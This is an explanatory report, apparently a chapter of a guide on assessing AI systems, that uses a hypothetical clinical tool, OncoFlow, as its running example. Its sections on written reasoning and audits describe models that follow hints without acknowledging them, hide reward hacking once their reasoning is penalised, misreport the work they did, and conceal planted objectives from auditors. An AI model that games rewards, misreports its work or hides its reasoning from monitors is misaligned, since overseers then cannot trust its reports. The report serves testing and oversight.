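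Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. Among the influenced answers, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

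These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. Three automatic methods applied to Young's cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, some of the methods agreed with each other hardly more often than chance. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, especially if the figures come from different papers.

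A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. If OncoFlow's screen shows a summary instead of the full reasoning, the tester should run the hint experiment on the summary. Acknowledgement rates can also vary with the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

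Most of these experiments put the cue in the user's message, whereas a system like OncoFlow gets much of its information from documents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. A cue revealed the user's leanings, either in a short summary or in raw material such as emails. They placed the cue, with identical wording, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how a model receives a document it has looked up.

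All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the cue came through a tool or when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between the two routes ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Misunderstanding the cues is an unlikely explanation, because the 11 models that took a separate reading test each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time.

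### Tasks that need written steps

A model can follow a hint, such as a Stanford professor's suggested answer, without working anything out, so the hint experiment may make written reasoning look worse than it would on harder tasks. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a task takes more computation than a model can do in a single pass through its network, the model has to write down intermediate steps, which a monitor can then read. In their experiment, Gemini models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When they had to calculate the hinted answer, they rarely followed the hint, and often wrote out the calculation when they did.

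Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly. They measured how often the model followed a hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, and was highest for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was near zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always mentioned them.

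This supports Emmons and colleagues, but it leaves open why the models ignored complex hints. The models may have been unable to decode the hints without written reasoning, or less likely to use them once they had to reason openly. A hint's complexity also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared each model's accuracy at decoding hints with and without written reasoning. On hints that required multiplying large numbers, written reasoning improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A tester would have to measure this again for each new model.

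The models usually wrote out their reasoning even when they could have decoded the hint without it. This is reassuring, but nobody had told them to conceal anything, and further training could remove the habit. OncoFlow's written steps are probably more informative when it combines several test results than when it copies an allergy from a letter, which takes very little computation.

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released many of the company's test sets and code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so outsiders can run similar tests. But some failures leave little trace in the reasoning. In the cases examined in *Why do models task game*, where models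 misreport the work they have done, the typical reasoning before a false report is just "Let me summarize what I've done."

### How training changes written reasoning

Developers often train models by rewarding good results, and a model may learn to get the reward without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. This is called reward hacking. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions such a shortcut, the model can reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcut while still taking it.

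Google found evidence of this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
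|---|---|
| Terms associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

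Other kinds of training pressure can have similar effects. The UK's AI Security Institute trained models with a penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a model had to track the results of coin flips, and a penalty for long reasoning made it use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence.

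Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports improvements early in one common kind of training, but they depended heavily on the training data. Dhoot and colleagues tracked OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After the model learned from worked examples, it followed more hints but usually mentioned them. After the next stage, which trained it on preferred and rejected answers, it followed fewer hints but more often presented the hinted answer as its own conclusion.

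A result from a hint experiment therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested. An assessor should ask whether the supplier has used the written reasoning to reward or penalise the model, and should repeat the test after each update. New designs may also move more of the computation out of the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

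### Looking inside the model

A tester who has the model's weights can look for evidence in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. A probe is a small classifier that the tester trains on these numbers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* used probes to distinguish genuine reasoning from justifications for a given answer. The researchers first removed the hint or instruction from the text so that the probe couldn't just detect it. They also randomly reshuffled the labels 200 times to estimate how well a probe would do by luck.

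A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. A probe could probably detect a patient's sex in OncoFlow's activations if the letter mentions it, even if sex has no effect on the suggested treatment. The tester also needs labelled examples, so a probe can find only information that someone has thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. A person or another model then names each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. These names are guesses, and changing a feature to see what happens to the output gives stronger evidence.

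*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes tests on two models in which researchers had planted objectives. One objective was to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and the passages that most strongly activated the relevant features named the dessert. When the researchers suppressed such features, the planted behaviour fell from 100% to zero. However, they found the features by comparing texts that showed the behaviour with texts that didn't, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw would have no such texts to compare.

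Attribution graphs trace how a model reached one output. The tester replaces parts of the network with a more readable approximation built from features, then maps which features strengthened or weakened others. A graph for OncoFlow might run from "amoxicillin" and "rash" to "drug allergy" and then to the entry in the patient's record. Such a graph comes closest to answering the doctor's question, but it describes the approximation and covers only one letter. The tester should therefore change the important features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

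### Blind audits with planted flaws

All these methods need testing too, and one way is to give auditors a model with a known flaw and see whether they find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave it 52 false beliefs about how these programs grade answers, such as that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide its objective.

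Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the flaw was. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, carefully chosen prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. A hospital that buys OncoFlow would usually have only the fourth team's level of access.

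The experiment involved only one model and four teams. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the data, so the results can't show which kind of access mattered more. The flaw was also artificial. The training data contained documents describing the false beliefs, and an accidental flaw may not leave such obvious evidence.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger version of the exercise. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to reveal them when asked. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every audit, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

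| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Adjusting activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's reply, with many generated openings | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |

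The three best tools did not need access to the model's activations, and sparse autoencoders helped little. This seems to conflict with the earlier audit, but one successful method there was searching the training data, which the agent couldn't do. Some tools did well when the researchers judged their output directly but didn't help the agent, which used them too little, couldn't separate clues from noise, or failed to turn the clues into a correct guess. A skilled human auditor might do better with the same tools.

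Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of investigations when the model had learned it from documents that described it, but helped much less when the model had learned it from example conversations. A method that works well on one kind of planted flaw may therefore miss a flaw that arose in another way.

*Diff Mining* compares a model's word predictions before and after training. On the model with 52 false beliefs, it picked out "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", which appear in two of the beliefs. On Spanish text, it picked out colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers that Marks and colleagues had held out for testing. To use this method, an auditor needs the model from before the training, which suppliers rarely provide.

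Researchers also have to check that the model really has the flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two requirements in advance for 13 AuditBench models. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven met both requirements, and the paper's detection method worked on all seven. If the researchers had included the other six, they could have blamed the method for missing behaviours that those models hardly showed.

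Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses at what it is, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. An auditor who reports a hidden flaw in every system would do well on such a test but wouldn't help a buyer tell which systems are flawed. A fairer test would include some models with nothing planted, without telling the auditors how many, and also count the flaws they report in those models.

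## Experiments on whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation of OncoFlow's output may still not help a doctor. Suppose the screen correctly shows that the model suggested a drug because of a high platelet count. A doctor in a hurry may skip the explanation, and one who reads it may not know whether a high platelet count is a good reason to prescribe that drug. She may also trust the suggestion more just because it comes with an explanation. Deletion tests and blind audits can't reveal these problems because they test the model and its explanations without a user, so researchers have to run experiments with people.

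### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations into three levels by who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Participants and task | Possible version for OncoFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task, or part of it | Oncologists choose treatments with and without the explanations |
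| Human-grounded | People, often without special training, doing a simplified task | Members of the public read an explanation and predict what the tool will suggest |
| Functionally grounded | No people; a formula stands in for the quality of the explanation | A program deletes the highlighted words and records the change in output |

Application-grounded experiments give the strongest evidence but are the hardest to run, since experts such as oncologists have little time to spare. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend including explanations written by people as a baseline. Human-grounded experiments are easier to run and still common. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, classifies its online experiment as human-grounded.

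Functionally grounded tests make the most sense once experiments have shown that the type of explanation being tested is useful to people. Without such experiments, a supplier can show that its explanations score well on a formula, but not that a higher score benefits anyone.

### What the experiments measure

Some experiments test whether people can predict the model's output, which indicates how well they understand the model. Others test whether people notice its errors, or whether they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. In many experiments, researchers also ask people how much they trust the system. Trust is the easiest of these to measure, but surveys such as those of 16 clinicians and 19 trainee doctors in the UK's AI Airlock record people's opinions rather than the decisions they make.

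People can come to trust an AI tool more while making worse decisions with it. In an invented example, doctors choose between two treatments for each of 100 patients, and the tool suggests the right one for 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Right suggestions followed | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
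| Correct decisions | 78 | 76 |

The explanations persuade doctors to follow eight more right suggestions and ten more wrong ones. If the tool were right for 90 patients and the doctors followed and rejected suggestions at the same rates, the explanations would raise the number of correct decisions from 79 to 83. They would appear to help, even though the doctors would still miss most of the tool's errors. An experiment should therefore report the results for right and wrong suggestions separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice, so the experiment couldn't detect whether explanations led them to follow more wrong advice.

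People often accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

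### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The model used either two or eight features, and the screen either showed or hid its formula.

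People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though copying the model exactly would have made their estimates for typical apartments more accurate on average. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in the model, but this did not affect how closely they followed it.

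The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. Information overload may be the reason, because the difference essentially disappeared when the researchers pointed out on screen that the apartment was unusual. But in an experiment where people made their own estimates before seeing the model's, those who saw the formula were better at correcting errors.

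Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded them to agree with it would raise their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, which was still less than the 87% the AI achieved alone.

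Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%. Those who also saw which words in the review led to that answer got 88%, so the explanations added no measurable benefit.

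On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, the average combined two opposite effects: explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations appeared to help even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily spot its mistakes.

### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes of patients' acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Seeing a standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the prediction.

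The researchers also showed them deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The improvement from heatmaps was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit.

The heatmaps did contain evidence of the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and that some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia when the model had highlighted areas outside the lungs. A clinician who sees a heatmap over the bones has to work out that the model is estimating age, and then decide to ignore the prediction.

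Other experiments with medical images have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

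### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

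Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination usually beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone. One research team tested this on two tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identifying birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

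Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers and show a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002).

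The researchers treat this encouraging result as exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways from those without. A gain over people working alone also doesn't show that anyone noticed the AI's errors. If the AI is better than the people, explanations can produce such a gain just by making people agree with it more often.

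### Experiments with language models

Giving doctors a capable language model doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% among physicians with access to a model and 74% among those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

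*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of AI advice matters. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan.

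| Output shown | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

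Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, 7.2 points better than a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the list of five, because radiologists who saw the steps followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 patients correctly when it wrote out its steps. The advantage remained after adjusting for whether the model was right. It was not significant among the cases where the model did equally well in every format, although the model's help also made less difference in those cases.

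Explanations from the same kind of model can help on one task and not on another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first had 27 people work out the missing panel in visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they were then shown an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

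In another experiment, 80 people answered LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw explanations from a language model got 72.5%. The explanations improved people's reliance on the AI, making them more likely to follow its right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and to correct its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). However, each group had only 20 people, and those who saw explanations still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

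*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who couldn't easily check a model's answers. The participants were high school graduates, who judged answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, so the other two columns of the table determine the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

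| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. People shown these arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but those shown the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements. With 25 people in each group and eight problems each, differences of a few points could be due to chance. A two-sided explanation still seems worth trying in OncoFlow, which could list the reasons against a treatment next to the reasons for it.

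### When explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they let people check whether the answer is correct, which most tasks don't easily allow. This fits many of the results. Someone answering an LSAT question can check each step of an argument against the text, but a heatmap over a lung image doesn't let a clinician confirm that the patient has pneumonia.

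The LSAT results also suggest that an explanation has to contain enough for people to check. Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations were at most two sentences long, and people who saw them did not do measurably better than people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that study, and people who saw them got 55.5% right, compared with 72.5% for those who saw the language model's explanations.

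People also need a reason to make the effort of checking an AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How often people accepted wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was on offer. In some conditions, explanations reduced this overreliance. A busy doctor may be weighing effort against benefit in a similar way when she skips an explanation that would take longer to read than the letter.

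An explanation for a wrong AI prediction can still help people find the right answer. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, readers of radiology reports who had been wrong on their own sometimes switched to the correct answer after seeing such an explanation.

Checkable evidence may be more useful than a fluent argument. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. OncoFlow could therefore link each extracted fact to the sentence it came from. A doctor could then check a penicillin allergy in seconds, though checking a treatment suggestion would take longer, even with a link to the guideline.

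### From a short experiment to daily work

Most of these experiments are brief and have low stakes. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 13 minutes on the reviews, earned five cents for each correct answer plus bonuses for high scores, and learned immediately whether they were right, whereas an oncologist may wait months to find out whether a treatment worked. Results from online workers also may not apply to professionals. In *AutoAnalysis*, online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants.

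Researchers also need many AI errors to study. The AI was wrong in 50% of Palod and colleagues' problems and 40% of Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions. If OncoFlow's suggestions were wrong 5% of the time, a doctor who reviewed 20 cases would see only one error on average, so 100 doctors would have about 100 chances in total to catch an error. Doctors would probably also be less watchful with a tool that is nearly always right.

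A half-hour experiment also wouldn't show how people's habits and skills change with use. A doctor may read every explanation in the first week and none by the third month, or she may gradually learn which kinds of letter confuse the tool. After relying on it for years, she may lose some of the skill needed to catch its mistakes.

Real use may also be less worrying than the laboratory results suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real consultations, tested whether doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments directly. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is some evidence against copying, but the notes could also look alike because the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed.

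Before switching OncoFlow on, a hospital could run a small experiment using past cases and including some wrong suggestions. It could borrow a method from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, in which researchers shuffled the reasons behind an AI's insulin doses and showed them to clinicians without saying they were faulty. If the hospital's doctors made equally good decisions with real and shuffled reasons, the content of the explanations would probably not be helping them.

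## Simulators, testbeds and experimentation facilities

Testing a system on past cases does not show the effects of its actions. This matters most for robots and vehicles, because each movement changes what their sensors pick up next. If a weeding robot turns slightly too far, its camera shows a different strip of soil, the next correction starts from there, and the error may grow. Testers therefore need an environment that responds to the system. They usually begin with a simulation and then replace simulated parts with real ones.

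### From simulation to the field

The stages in the table largely follow those in *AI Sandboxes*, by Singh and colleagues, with a weeding robot as the example.

| Stage | What is real | What testers can learn | Cost and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | At most the control software | How the robot copes with thousands of variations of a modelled field | Cheap per run, but errors in the model can go unnoticed |
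| Software in the loop | The software that will ship | Whether its programs work together | Commands or data can leak out through real network connections |
| Hardware in the loop | The software, its onboard computer and some sensors or motors | Real delays and responses to faults | Special equipment; moving parts can cause damage |
| Physical test site | The whole robot | Stopping distances and behaviour on real ground | Days of staff time for a small number of trials |
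| Limited field trial | The whole robot on a working farm | Effects of weather, people and animals that nobody planned for | Direct harm to people or crops |

Later test stages don't replace earlier ones. A field trial can't reveal the cause of a software fault that wasn't logged, and simulation can't show how fast a real relay cuts the power. The step from software to hardware in the loop needs particular care, because a late message that would only have spoiled a simulation can now move a motor. The emergency stop also has to work independently of the queue that carries other commands, or the robot will keep moving when that queue jams.

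*Agri-Sim* (2026), a simulator for greenhouse robots, shows what the first stages of testing can leave untested. A navigation trial succeeded if the centre of the robot's base came within 250 mm of its goal in 120 seconds without a collision. The researchers recorded only success or failure, and did not measure message delays between the simulator and the robot's software. The University of Lincoln's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) requires a robot to react within half a second of detecting an obstacle and to stay at least 300 mm away from it. Passing every trial in the simulator would provide no evidence that a robot meets either requirement.

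The Lincoln procedure also requires the robot to detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials. A robot that succeeds in 19 of 20 trials meets this requirement, but its true detection rate could be as low as about 78% (at 95% confidence). Small samples are a common problem in physical tests because each trial takes so long. *Agibot* (2026) describes tests of a farm robot on an indoor-style course with rails, removable soil and 3D-printed plants. The researchers ran five trials per configuration, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. They varied the light only with a medium layer of soil, and the soil only in medium light, so they never tested the robot in poor light on heavy soil.

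Measurements are more precise at a dedicated site. In agrifoodTEF's *ARPA 1* test at Montoldre, France, a robot drives towards a standard obstacle while a laser tracker measures how it stops. The test takes about three days, requires a representative of the manufacturer to attend, and may not be possible on winter soil. In a related test, *ARPA 4*, staff put mannequins in front of the robot in artificial crop rows. Mannequins don't step sideways or bend down to pick something up, so a farm trial would still need someone nearby who can stop the machine.

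OncoFlow is only software, but its developer could test it in similar stages. The developer could run the tool on invented patients, then connect the finished software to a copy of the hospital's record system, after checking that the copy can't send prescriptions to the real pharmacy. The hospital could then run the tool in shadow mode, where it processes real letters but clinicians don't see its suggestions. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study on AI in healthcare, participants described such systems as "ghost third readers" of medical scans. Shadow mode shows how accurate the tool is on the hospital's own letters, with little risk to patients, but not how clinicians would respond to it.

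### The parts of a sandbox

Singh and colleagues use "sandbox" to mean the whole experiment around a system, at any stage. They divide it into eight parts and illustrate them with a warehouse robot at the hardware-in-the-loop stage.

| Part | In the warehouse example |
|---|---|
| System under test (*U*) | The controller that the company will deploy |
| Environment (*E*) | A modelled warehouse, plus a real gripper holding a load |
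| Boundary (*B*) | A separate network and a guarded work area |
| Inputs (*C*) | Object positions and added delays, which the testers choose |
| Monitors (*M*) | Measurements of force and of when commands arrive |
| Interventions (*I*) | A safety relay that trips if the force exceeds a limit |
| Records (*A*) | The measurements, the controller version and the gripper's calibration |
| Residual risk (*R*) | Contact with people, and delays that nobody tested |

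An assessor can use the list to find gaps in a supplier's report. For example, if the report contains a complete record of forces but no calibration file for the gripper, the assessor can't tell whether a reading of 50 newtons was accurate, so the record can't support a claim about safe contact.

### The weakest-link rule

To judge how far an experiment supports a deployment claim, Singh and colleagues grade the evidence on up to 15 dimensions, such as timing, sensor realism and containment. The grades are Absent, Weak, Moderate and Strong. Evidence that is too unclear to grade counts as Absent. The support for claim *D* is then at most

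*L*(*D*) = the lowest grade among the dimensions that *D* needs

A dimension belongs on the list if a failure there would be enough to invalidate the claim.

One of the four worked examples is a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm does well on a large set of simulated tasks and on a smaller set that researchers have matched with real ones. The supplier claims that the arm can safely share a workspace with people.

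| Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| Recording of what happened | Strong |
| Control over the test conditions | Strong |
| Number of runs | Strong |
| Agreement between simulated and real results on ordinary tasks | Moderate |
| Contact forces and the arm's physical response | Weak |
| Delay between seeing and acting | Weak |
| Attacks and faults, such as an object that triggers a hidden behaviour | Weak |

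The claim is graded Weak. Ten times as many simulated runs would not raise the grade, since the number of runs is already graded Strong. The supplier would have to improve all three Weak grades. Even if they all became Strong, the matched tasks would limit the claim to Moderate. The existing evidence does support a narrower claim about how the model compares with others on those tasks.

The supplier could instead add a device that limits the arm's force whatever the model does. The safety claim would then depend mainly on the device, so the testers would have to show that it responds quickly enough and covers every dangerous movement. If the device used the same camera as the model, a fault in the camera could cause both to fail.

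The rule helps in deciding what to measure next, but the grades are judgements, and Singh and colleagues did not run new experiments to check them. A Weak grade does not mean that the arm is dangerous. Even Strong grades throughout would not prove it safe, because parts that each passed their own test can still cause faults in combination. The assessment also depends on who lists the necessary dimensions. Singh and colleagues forbid removing a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but a supplier who never thought of hidden triggers would leave that dimension out in good faith.

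### The gap between simulation and reality

The Moderate grade in the example depends on a direct comparison. SIMPLER, the method that Singh and colleagues cite, runs the same robot controllers on matching simulated and real tasks, then checks whether the controllers rank in the same order and respond similarly to changes in conditions. Invented figures for three controllers show why the order of the scores and their size are separate questions.

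| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 61% | 31 points |
| B | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| C | 70% | 24% | 46 points |

Here the simulator is useful for choosing a controller but predicts its success rate poorly. Subtracting a standard 30 points from every simulated score wouldn't fix this, because controller C loses 46. If a developer keeps adjusting controllers until they do well in the simulator, the simulated ranking may also stop matching the real one, because some of the improvements will exploit the simulator's errors.

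Developers commonly narrow the gap between simulation and reality by measuring the real machine and adjusting the simulator to match, or by randomly varying properties such as friction and lighting during training so that the controller learns to cope with a range of conditions. The second method supports claims only about the properties and ranges that the developers varied. If they kept the gripper's stiffness fixed, for example, even thousands of simulations provide no evidence about how the controller handles a different stiffness.

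Some newer simulators are themselves AI models, such as Cosmos, which generates video-like worlds for training robots. These worlds can look realistic even when objects touch and move in physically impossible ways, so a tester has to check the physics separately from the appearance. Singh and colleagues compared families of test environments, from driving simulators to industrial testbeds, and gave none of them a Strong grade for sensor realism, physical response or agreement with real results. The standard was demanding because they graded each family against a full deployment claim. A supplier who relies on simulation alone for such a claim should still expect an assessor to ask for real measurements.

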